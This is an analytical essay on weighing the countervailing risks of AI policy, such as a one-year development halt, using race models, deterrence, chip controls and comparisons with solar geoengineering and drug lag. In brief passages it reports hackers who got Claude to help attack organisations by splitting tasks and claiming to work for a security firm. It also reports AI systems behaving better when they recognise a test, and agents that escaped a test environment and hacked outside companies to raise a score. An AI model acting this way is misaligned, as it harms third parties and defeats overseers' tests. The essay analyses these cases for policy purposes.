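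Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, give the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. They assume an 80 percent chance that the terrorists belong to one class and a 20 percent chance that they belong to another. In 10,000 simulations of each class, the first tried to hijack a plane 84 percent of the time and the second 39 percent, for a weighted average of 75 percent. This figure applies with or without marshals, because the marshals are undercover and terrorists can respond only to what they think the policy is. On a scale from 0 to 100, the government's expected result is 74 with marshals and 46 without. The inputs are invented, but with the same payoffs, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempted hijacking is above 31 percent.

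The two-site problem is more sensitive to assumptions about the attacker. Suppose the attacker looks for the larger loss with probability m and otherwise keeps to the old 80–20 pattern. Protecting only the first site then leads to an expected loss of 20 + 40m, compared with 41 for splitting the budget, so the split is better once m exceeds about 53 percent. An adviser who puts m at 40 percent would protect the first site, while one who puts it at 70 percent would split the budget. Past attacks on unguarded sites give them little evidence about how attackers behave when one is guarded. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about how an opponent makes decisions "concept uncertainty". If the advisers can't resolve it, the defender again faces deep uncertainty.

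Deep uncertainty also returns when the attacker has to guess what the defender will do, because the defender must then model the attacker's model of the defender, which may include a model of the attacker, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua end this regress when the defender runs out of information. At that level they use a "noninformative" distribution, for example by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and test whether the recommendation depends on it. If it does, they advise gathering more intelligence, but a defender who can't get any must choose without a defensible probability. Banks and colleagues note that in experiments people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. This makes the problem more manageable with human opponents, though a government's planning staff or an AI system might go further.

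A wrong model can leave the defender worse off than no model. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has divided resources equally between two sites and believes the attackers overestimate the strength of the first. Under the method, the defender's best choice is to move 15 percent of all resources from the first site to the second, in full view of the attackers. The method predicts a 94 percent chance that they will then attack the second site, and a rise in the chance that the attack fails from 50 to about 63 percent. But if the attackers know the original division, they will choose the weakened first site, and the chance that they fail drops to 35 percent.

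The simulated attackers can also choose only from attacks the analyst has listed, so the method doesn't solve the problem of unimagined catastrophes. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes its own version of the method as more comprehensive than standard approaches but "more demanding in terms of analysis". The benefit is that the defender has to state assumptions about the opponent, which critics can then challenge one by one.

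### A probability that depends on the policy

For a countervailing risk that comes from chance, the expected harm under policy d is

Σ p(s) × L(d, s),

where s is an event such as a storm and L(d, s) is the harm it does under that policy. The probability p(s) is the same for every policy, so an analyst can estimate it once and then compare the options. When people or systems respond to the policy, the expected harm is

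Σ p(a | d) × L(d, a),

and the risk is *endogenous*, because its probability depends on the policy itself. Drivers and parents create endogenous risks too, but an adversary's response is harder to carry over from one policy to another, because it shifts toward whatever the new policy leaves exposed.

Wiener's formula, ΔTR − ΔCR, still applies, but the analyst can't estimate ΔCR first and weigh it afterwards. The analyst has to estimate how the opponent would respond to each version of the policy, and may have to do this for the target risk too. A break-even point can still help if it concerns behavior after the policy takes effect. In the two-site example, protecting only the first site is better than the split if at least 37.5 percent of attacks would still hit that site once it had guards, which the historical figure of 80 percent can't establish.

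The probability that a developer will secretly continue during the one-year halt therefore depends on how inspections are carried out. If inspectors visit only the largest data centers, a developer can spread the work over smaller ones. If a government estimates the risk assuming thorough inspections and then cuts the inspection budget, it has to estimate the risk again.

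## How rivals, firms and AI systems change the risks of AI policy

A developer can respond to AI policy by hiding work from inspectors. People who misuse models, foreign governments and the models themselves may respond too. These actors see different parts of a policy and have different ways to evade it.

### Who responds, and to what

*Malicious users* can see what a model refuses to do and then reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations. They broke the operation into small tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. During the one-year halt, such users would keep their existing models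 but would not get a more capable one.

*Rival states* can read export rules, photograph data centers from space and spy on companies. They can match a slowdown, exploit it, cheat on an agreement or sabotage the other side. The best evidence about their behavior comes from American controls on chip exports.

*Developers* know the rules in detail and watch one another's releases. They can design a product to fall just under a threshold, move work abroad, lobby, or relax their own standards when a competitor does. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps that year to pause training while they investigated incidents.

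*AI systems* can sometimes recognize a test and behave better in it than they would in use. Developers have seen this in several frontier models, so a rule that relies on test results may let a dangerous model through.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of how developers respond to one another. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory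 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So it has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

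With a lead of 0.1 and total enmity, the leader can take precautions of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If enmity is 0.25 and the lead is the same, the leader can take precautions of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

More teams raise the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average gap between the top two falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

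Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In an example with two teams, if neither knows anything about capabilities, even its own, each sets its level of precaution at one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each team knows its own capability, the chance rises to 67 percent, and the average stays there if they also know each other's. This weakens one possible objection to inspections, that they make a race more dangerous by revealing capabilities, because a developer usually knows how good its own models are and inspections mainly tell it about others.

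The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the winner takes everything, that precautions always slow teams down and that nobody can enforce an agreement. Later work changed some of these assumptions. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that the effect of regulation depends on how long it takes to win. If a team can win quickly, those who ignore safety come out ahead and regulation may be necessary, but in some slower races society benefits from more risk-taking, and the same regulation would do harm. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager assume that a lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. In their model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities take more risks if they are close and fewer if they are far apart.

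Precautions may also bring commercial benefits. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in this being true. But if recruits and customers reward caution, a careful team loses less speed than it does in the model.

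### Deterrence between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that states wouldn't accept defeat the way the losing teams do in the race model. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage from AI would try to stop the project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb data centers if those failed. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect an attempt to gain dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They suggest making it more stable by telling rivals in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections.

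If they are right, continuing at full speed also carries the countervailing risk that a frightened rival will attack, a risk that comparisons with a halt often leave out. A slowdown might then lower the danger of war as well as the danger from AI.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeded, when its progress may be unclear. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on this problem. Chips and buildings are visible, but a breakthrough in algorithms may not be, so a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks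 and Khoja replied with a defence of deterrence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

Better intelligence would me­an fewer mistaken attacks, but it would also make sabotage easier.

 
Inspections that both sides accept would reduce false alarms, though they would also show each side where the other's important data centers are.

### Chip controls and distillation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and each tightening has led to a new response. Nvidia first designed the A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them within the limits. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained its model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip the US had by then banned from export to China, in October 2023.

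Chinese companies also rented computing power from data centers abroad, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing any. Like the attacker in the two-site example, they took a route the defense had left open. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

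The controls can still have an effect when firms find workarounds, because a workaround can be slow or expensive. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power. An analyst would have overestimated the effect of the original controls by estimating it from the number of chips kept out of China, but would have underestimated the effect of the new rule by assuming that Chinese firms could always find an equally good substitute.

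Scarce computing power also makes *distillation* more attractive. A developer distills a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation and accused the US of seeking a monopoly (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

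The ministry issued a denial but also defended distillation. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Sources in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) also disagree about how much it has helped. One unnamed US official calls it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

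### The "pacing the frontier" episode

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

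A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures on its website. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. Their explanation resembles the race model, since they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

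Dario Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
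3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also called for slower development that weekend. But in his essay, Amodei also urged Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers.

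Several Chinese institutions objected to the essay. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times used the phrase "Cold War playbook", the foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the US wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained more specifically that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's computing power.

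The United States can consistently restrict China's access to chips and propose a joint slowdown, because rivals that fear the same accident can accept a shared limit even while they compete over everything else. But chip controls give China a reason to see any American proposal for a slowdown as another way of holding it back.

American critics had other objections. President Trump said that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition was dangerous but didn't want the industry to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

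Some cooperation followed. Musk suggested that American companies and three or four leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require outside evaluators. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that evaluators can't change a company's behavior unless somebody can make the company fix the problems they find.

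On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would open a channel to communicate about AI incidents (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Four days later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would add mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors.

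The episode is weak evidence for either side of the debate about restraint. China didn't offer to slow down, but nobody had offered to slow down in return. The incident channel shows that rivals can cooperate on practical matters despite public hostility. But the two leaders had already been expected to discuss AI, so Amodei's essay may have had nothing to do with the channel.

### How a pause could backfire

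Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. The table sorts them by who or what causes the harm and also shows whether verification, reciprocity or a time limit might help.

| Cause | How it could backfire | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Work moves underground or to less careful countries | Verification, reciprocity |
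| | States notice AI's strategic value and compete harder | Reciprocity |
| | Parties to an agreement cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Verification |
| **No opponent needed** | Bad rules add paperwork without reducing the danger | None of the three |
| | An exemption for national security moves work to the military | Verification of military projects |
| | A recession makes people more pessimistic and hostile | Time limit |
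| | Existing dangers last longer without better AI to reduce them | Time limit |
| | The enforcement system pushes society toward totalitarianism | Time limit |
| | Chips and algorithms pile up, so AI advances explosively afterwards | Time limit |
| **Political reactions** | An early pause looks pointless, and people refuse a later one | None of the three |
| | Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe occurs, and those who gave them lose credibility | None of the three |
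| | Some campaigners become extremists and the debate polarizes | None of the three |
| | AI's supporters close ranks and sideline safety researchers | None of the three |
| | A temporary pause becomes permanent | Time limit |

Design could therefore reduce nine of the fourteen, but the remedies can conflict. Verification requires inspectors with real powers, which makes the enforcement system more dangerous, and few governments would open secret military projects to foreign inspectors. A short pause limits the build-up of chips but gives researchers less time, and a rival may wait for it to end.

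Bostrom calls these effects "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate their probabilities. Five of them come from the campaign for a pause, not the pause itself. A government deciding now whether to adopt the one-year halt can't avoid harm that campaigners have already done. One of the five, the loss of credibility after unheeded warnings, can happen only if the government doesn't pause, so it should count as a risk of not pausing.

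The mix of risks also depends on who pauses. A leading developer can pause without inspectors until a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that leads are currently a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer and is harder to end. Bostrom also suggests that if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle. This plan combines verification, reciprocity and a time limit, and would be safer in most of these respects than a one-year halt by the US alone.

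### If the other side won't stop

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that American restraint is pointless because China won't stop. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes this side. The argument holds only if China intends to continue whatever the US does, the American lead is too small to trade some of it for safety, and neither country can check what the other is doing. Falling behind must also be worse than the danger that restraint would remove.

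Suppose the US government rates the expected harm of each outcome as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| | China slows down | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 5 | 30 |
| **US continues** | 3 | 20 |

If China's choice doesn't depend on America's, continuing is better for the US in both columns. If China faces the same numbers, both continue and each suffers 20 instead of 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here the argument against unilateral restraint is correct.

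But suppose China would never slow down first and would match an American slowdown with probability p. The expected harm to the US is then 20 if it continues and 5p + 30(1 − p) if it slows down, so slowing down is less harmful if p is above 40 percent. An unmatched slowdown would do less harm if the US ended it as soon as it saw China pressing ahead. If that reduced the harm from 30 to 24, the threshold would fall to about 21 percent.

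Both countries would still be tempted to cheat once they had slowed down, because 3 is better than 5. If discovery would send them back to racing, cheating doesn't pay when the chance of discovery d satisfies

3(1 − d) + 20d > 5, so d > 12 percent.

Verification can thus be far from perfect and still work, provided that an unrestrained race is much worse than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe will reject that condition. If the harm from both sides continuing were 6 instead of 20, the US should slow down first only if it were more than 96 percent sure that China would follow. Much of the disagreement about China therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

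Substantial evidence supports the pessimistic premises. Trump wants to keep the American lead, Chinese officials distrust American proposals, and the two governments have agreed only on a channel for incidents. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic can't see what is happening in a Chinese military laboratory. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, the security specialist John Strand argues that restrictions by single companies or countries are unlikely to hold until the US, China and the main developers negotiate together.

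But policy can change some of these premises. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, and the United States would give up little by testing China's intentions with an offer to slow down only if China does too. China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Such statements are easy to make, but they give American negotiators something specific to ask about.

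Chip controls could lengthen the American lead, giving developers more time for safety work if they chose to use it that way. The controls also make China less likely to trust an offer of joint restraint. A government that counts the longer lead as a benefit therefore can't assume that cooperation remains as likely as before.

The allegations about distillation weaken the claim that an American halt would give China the lead. If Chinese developers progress mainly by distilling American models, they could use a one-year halt to catch up with the existing models, but would then have no better ones to copy. They could overtake American developers more easily if distillation is only one of several sources of their progress.

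The argument that China would not follow is strongest against a year-long unilateral halt, which would probably outlast a US lead of a few months. It is much weaker against a slowdown shorter than the lead, because the US could stay ahead even if China never slowed down.

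## Solar geoengineering: a test of the method outside its original field

Rival states and the lack of a track record also complicate decisions about solar geoengineering, where analysts have already tried risk-risk analysis and drawn detailed criticism. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The most studied method is to release reflective particles, usually sulfates, about 20 to 25 kilometers up. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, throwing about 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooling the world by 0.3 to 0.5°C over the next two years. Once the equipment existed, a program might cost only a few billion dollars a year. The particles last a year or two, so the releases would have to continue. The releases would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying.

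Solar geoengineering resembles AI fairly closely. Nobody has deployed it on a large scale, and *Facts and Myths*, an explainer from the website SRM360, mentions only a few small outdoor experiments. Some of the damage could be permanent. If a large program stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years, a "termination shock" that could drive species to extinction. One country could also change the temperature of all the others without their consent. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage.

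### The 2022 risk-risk report

Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Radiation Modification*, applied the framework that Graham and Wiener had developed for ordinary regulation. Wiener was one of the seven authors. They took climate change as the target risk and compared a world with solar geoengineering to a world without it. In each of their three scenarios, deployment begins in 2040, when the world is about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization:

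- *Peak shaving.* Countries cut emissions deeply and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Geoengineering holds warming at 1.5°C during a temporary overshoot and then ends.
- *Half-warming.* Countries cut emissions moderately, and geoengineering keeps the temperature rise at half of what it would otherwise be.
- *Dependency.* Countries barely cut emissions and need more geoengineering every decade to stay at 1.5°C.

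The physical benefits of solar geoengineering include fewer heat extremes and slower ice melt. The physical risks include acid deposition in pristine regions, changes in the Asian monsoon and a delay of 25 to 50 years in the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Studies of crop yields have produced conflicting results. The political risks include conflict over who sets the global temperature, weaker efforts to cut emissions, and harm to regions that could not get compensation.

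Felgenhauer and colleagues could cite numbers for many physical effects, but they couldn't add them up or estimate the probability of a war. They placed the side effects on a chart of likelihood and severity, and labeled the positions "speculative estimates". They also couldn't tell how the side risks would grow as countries used more geoengineering. An invented example shows how much depends on that growth. Suppose the climate risk without geoengineering is 100, and offsetting a share x of the warming reduces it to 100(1 − x)², so the first bit of cooling helps most. Suppose also that the side risks reach 120 at full deployment.

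| How side risks grow | Total risk with no geoengineering | Total risk if it offsets 40% of warming | Total risk if it offsets all warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly at the start** (120√x) | 100 | 112 | 120 |
| **In proportion** (120x) | 100 | 84 | 120 |
| **Mostly at the end** (120x²) | 100 | 55 | 120 |

If the side risks grow in proportion to the amount of warming offset, the best choice is to offset 40 percent of the warming. If most of the side risks come with even a small deployment, as they might if any deployment could provoke a war, the best amount is zero. An analyst who knew the total risk at both extremes still couldn't say whether a small program was a good idea.

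Felgenhauer and colleagues point out that a ranking can still be more certain than the estimates behind it. Nobody knows exactly how much harm a degree of warming does, but this uncertainty affects every option. If harm rises with temperature, 2°C is better than 2.5°C whether a degree of warming kills a million people or ten million. The argument applies only to uncertainties that the options share. A war over control of the global temperature can happen only if somebody geoengineers or prepares to, so uncertainty about it doesn't cancel out.

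One later estimate shows how large the missing part could be. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, cite a calculation by Harding and three colleagues for the year 2080. Cooling the world by 1°C, from 2.5°C above the preindustrial average, would prevent 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year and cause 26,000 through ozone loss and acid deposition. That is a net gain of 374,000 lives a year. But suppose that a war between major powers would kill 100 million people. Geoengineering would cancel the whole gain if it raised the yearly chance of such a war by

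374,000 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37 percentage points.

Climate change can also cause conflict, so geoengineering might lower the chance of war rather than raise it. The deaths that analysts can count favor geoengineering by about fifteen to one, but a change in the risk of war too small to measure could reverse that result.

### McLaren's critique

Duncan McLaren, a climate politics researcher who once ran Friends of the Earth Scotland, has made the most detailed case against this kind of analysis. He has disclosed signing a proposal for an international non-use agreement, which would rule out deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding. In *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering* (2023), McLaren called the 2022 report the most developed attempt at a risk-risk analysis of the technology, but a preliminary one with too little on political and ethical risks. He examined the report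 more closely in 2025.

The report has about ten pages on physical effects, with dozens of references to modeling studies, and about three pages of general discussion on political risks. McLaren accepts that this imbalance reflects the published research. Page counts are a crude measure, and Felgenhauer and colleagues did write that a war or a sudden termination could be disastrous. Still, a reader who sees precise figures for ozone and a few paragraphs on war may conclude that scientists have covered most of the danger.

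A more damaging objection concerns governance. Most of the climate models behind the physical results assume in effect that a single competent authority runs the program, and the report suggests that good institutions and backup equipment could keep the political risks low. It makes no similar assumption about emission cuts, which fall well short of what is needed in two of the three scenarios. McLaren asks analysts to compare well-run geoengineering with well-run climate policy, or the failures of one with the failures of the other. Governments that could agree on how much to cool the planet might also be able to agree on deeper emission cuts.

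Wiener and colleagues reject the charge that such studies consider only ideal deployments, because they discuss unilateral use, weaker emission cuts and termination shock. The list of risks supports this reply, but the scenarios support it less well. In all three of the 2022 scenarios the program continues as planned, and none covers what happens after a war or a sudden stop.

McLaren also objects that the report treats the danger and the remedy as mostly independent, although climate risk depends partly on how people respond to the remedy. The prospect of cheap cooling may lead governments and oil companies to cut emissions less. Suppose that emissions are on course for 2.5°C of warming and geoengineering could reduce that by 1°C, to 1.5°C. If the prospect of geoengineering weakens emission cuts enough to put the world on course for 3°C, geoengineering reduces warming only to 2°C. If the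 program then fails, the world gets 3°C instead of the 2.5°C it would have had if nobody had considered geoengineering, and it is too late to cut the earlier emissions.

Felgenhauer and colleagues did discuss this effect. They cited a review of ten studies that hadn't found it, and some research suggests that the thought of something as drastic as geoengineering makes people keener to cut emissions. McLaren considers this evidence one-sided. It is also indirect, since opinion surveys and game-theory models can't show what oil-exporting countries would do over several decades. Neither side has shown how large the effect would be, so a fair analysis would have to include scenarios with and without it.

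Finally, McLaren sees a kind of "bait and switch" in arguments for studying geoengineering. Advocates cite the threat of climate catastrophe to justify the research, then assess geoengineering with methods suited to road safety, averaging over outcomes and treating different harms as interchangeable. This criticism fits some advocates better than it fits the 2022 report, which calls climate risks "multiple" and "interacting" but not existential. It applies more directly to the break-even calculation for the one-year halt, which treats extinction as 8.3 billion separate deaths.

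McLaren wants to keep risk-risk analysis. The alternative used in security planning, where experts imagine the worst an enemy could do, would probably exaggerate the risks of geoengineering and end open research. McLaren recommends comparing more options, involving the people most exposed to harm, and repeating the analysis before each important step. Those steps include expanding research and allowing large outdoor experiments, because either could weaken emission cuts long before anyone deploys geoengineering.

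### Narrow and broad analysis

In their 2026 reply, Borsuk and colleagues argue that critics have mistaken a narrow form of risk-risk analysis for the whole method. A narrow analysis compares the risks of geoengineering with the climate risks it would reduce, all else being equal. A broad one compares many combinations of emission cuts, carbon removal, adaptation and geoengineering. It includes risks that nobody can quantify, such as international conflict, and the ways each policy would change people's behavior. It imposes no single metric and is "not a prescriptive decision rule", so people can use it alongside cost-benefit analysis, precaution or a theory of justice.

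Borsuk and colleagues also deny that analyzing geoengineering means endorsing it. They argue that if researchers refuse to study it, a country may still use it, perhaps hastily and without understanding the risks. All three helped write the 2022 report, and Wiener co-developed the original framework, so they have as much stake in the argument as McLaren.

The 2025 article by Wiener and colleagues illustrates a broad analysis by listing the good and bad effects of emission cuts, adaptation and geoengineering, both on the climate and on everything else. Sea walls can damage marine ecosystems, and replacing coal can mean accepting the risks of nuclear power or dams. A giant sunshade in space would avoid the acid deposition and ozone loss that sulfates cause, but countries might race to occupy the best orbital position. An analysis of physical effects alone would have made the sunshade look like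 a risk-superior option. However, the list "does not yet seek to quantify each risk", and it doesn't rank the policies.

The broad version answers several of McLaren's objections. It doesn't force a choice between geoengineering and unchecked warming, it accounts for politics, and it allows public debate about values. Wiener and colleagues are also right that public participation needs some analysis first, because organizers can't invite the people a policy would affect until they know who those people are.

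But the reply is a better defense of what the method could be than of how analysts have used it. The 2022 report mainly compares a world with geoengineering to a world without it. A follow-up, *Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), sets out a four-step procedure for comparing many possible actions, but its own initial comparison is between one specified deployment and none. If every fault in a published analysis is treated as a misuse of the method, then no published analysis can be evidence against the method itself.

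The broad version also has trouble ranking options. It can rule out a policy that is worse than another in every respect, but choosing among the rest requires a decision rule, which the method omits by design. Someone who counts expected deaths might support geoengineering because of the 374,000 lives a year. Someone who wants to avoid the worst possible outcome might oppose it for fear of war, or support it for fear of runaway climate damage. All of them could use the same list of risks and claim to have done a proper risk-risk analysis. Wiener's 1998 formula, ΔTR − ΔCR, gave regulators a rule for choosing. Without a fixed rule, the broad version can handle harms that nobody can count or express in one unit, but it can't determine which of the remaining policies to choose.

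Risk-risk analysis can still help people find measures that don't depend on the verdict on geoengineering. Wiener and colleagues propose regular international assessments and a monitoring system to detect preparations for deployment, and they expect both supporters and opponents of geoengineering to accept these measures. Monitoring is easier to agree on, since a ban needs a way to detect violations. The assessments may be less widely accepted than Wiener and colleagues expect, because the non-use proposal also opposes support for the technology in international institutions, and McLaren fears that research itself raises expectations.

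Their argument that refusing to analyze geoengineering won't prevent its use depends partly on who could act alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) features research suggesting that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. Wiener and colleagues cite Horton, Smith and Keith, who think ten countries have the technical ability to deploy a large program quickly, but only the United States and China have the power to do so over other countries' objections. So a reckless small state is probably not the main danger. But the argument still holds, because neither superpower needs permission from researchers elsewhere.

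### Which lessons apply to AI

The physical half of the 2022 report has no real equivalent for AI. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) points out that climate models let scientists study the physical effects of geoengineering without outdoor experiments. Volcanoes also provide a natural comparison. No model of that kind predicts what a more capable AI system will do, so an analysis of the one-year halt would have to rely mostly on the kind of reasoning in the report's three pages on politics.

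Geoengineering is also easier to adjust than AI. A government could start with a small amount and, if it hadn't come to depend on the program, stop and let the particles fall out within two years. Nobody can take back published model weights. Even so, learning from a cautious start would be slow, because a gradual program's effect on global temperature might be impossible to detect for two or three decades. People may react strategically to geoengineering, but a misaligned AI system, unlike sulfate particles, might itself react strategically.

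Monitoring AI would also be harder. A geoengineering program large enough to cool the planet would need visible infrastructure and leave detectable traces in the atmosphere, whereas better algorithms could let a secret AI project use fewer chips.

McLaren's objection about interaction applies more easily to AI. Like geoengineering, a halt in AI development temporarily holds back a danger without removing its cause. If developers expect the government to stop them in an emergency, they may spend less on safety beforehand. If chips and research ideas pile up during a long halt, ending it suddenly could cause something like a termination shock. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, and the geoengineering studies can't be used to estimate their size.

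The demand for symmetry also applies to AI. An analyst who assumes that governments would enforce a halt perfectly, as Carlsmith does in his estimate, should also consider how well the same governments could regulate AI without a halt. Governments capable of perfect enforcement could probably also make developers test their models properly and fix the problems they find, which would leave less risk for a halt to remove.

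## Drug lag: the evidence that delay can kill

Medicine has had compulsory testing for decades, so there are long records of how long it delays new drugs. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Some people would like a similar system for AI models. Patients who need the drug have to wait, and some die because of this delay, which is known as drug lag.

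### Two ways to be wrong

An approval agency can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless (a Type I error) or by withholding one that works (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, demanding stronger evidence keeps out more bad drugs but also more good ones.

The victims of a bad drug are much easier to find than the victims of a delayed one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from a website critical of the agency, gives the hypothetical example of a child who falls gravely ill from a side effect. Television reporters film the child in hospital, and the officials who approved the drug may face a hearing in Congress. If the same child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents will probably never hear of the drug. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes such patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

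An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to wait. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

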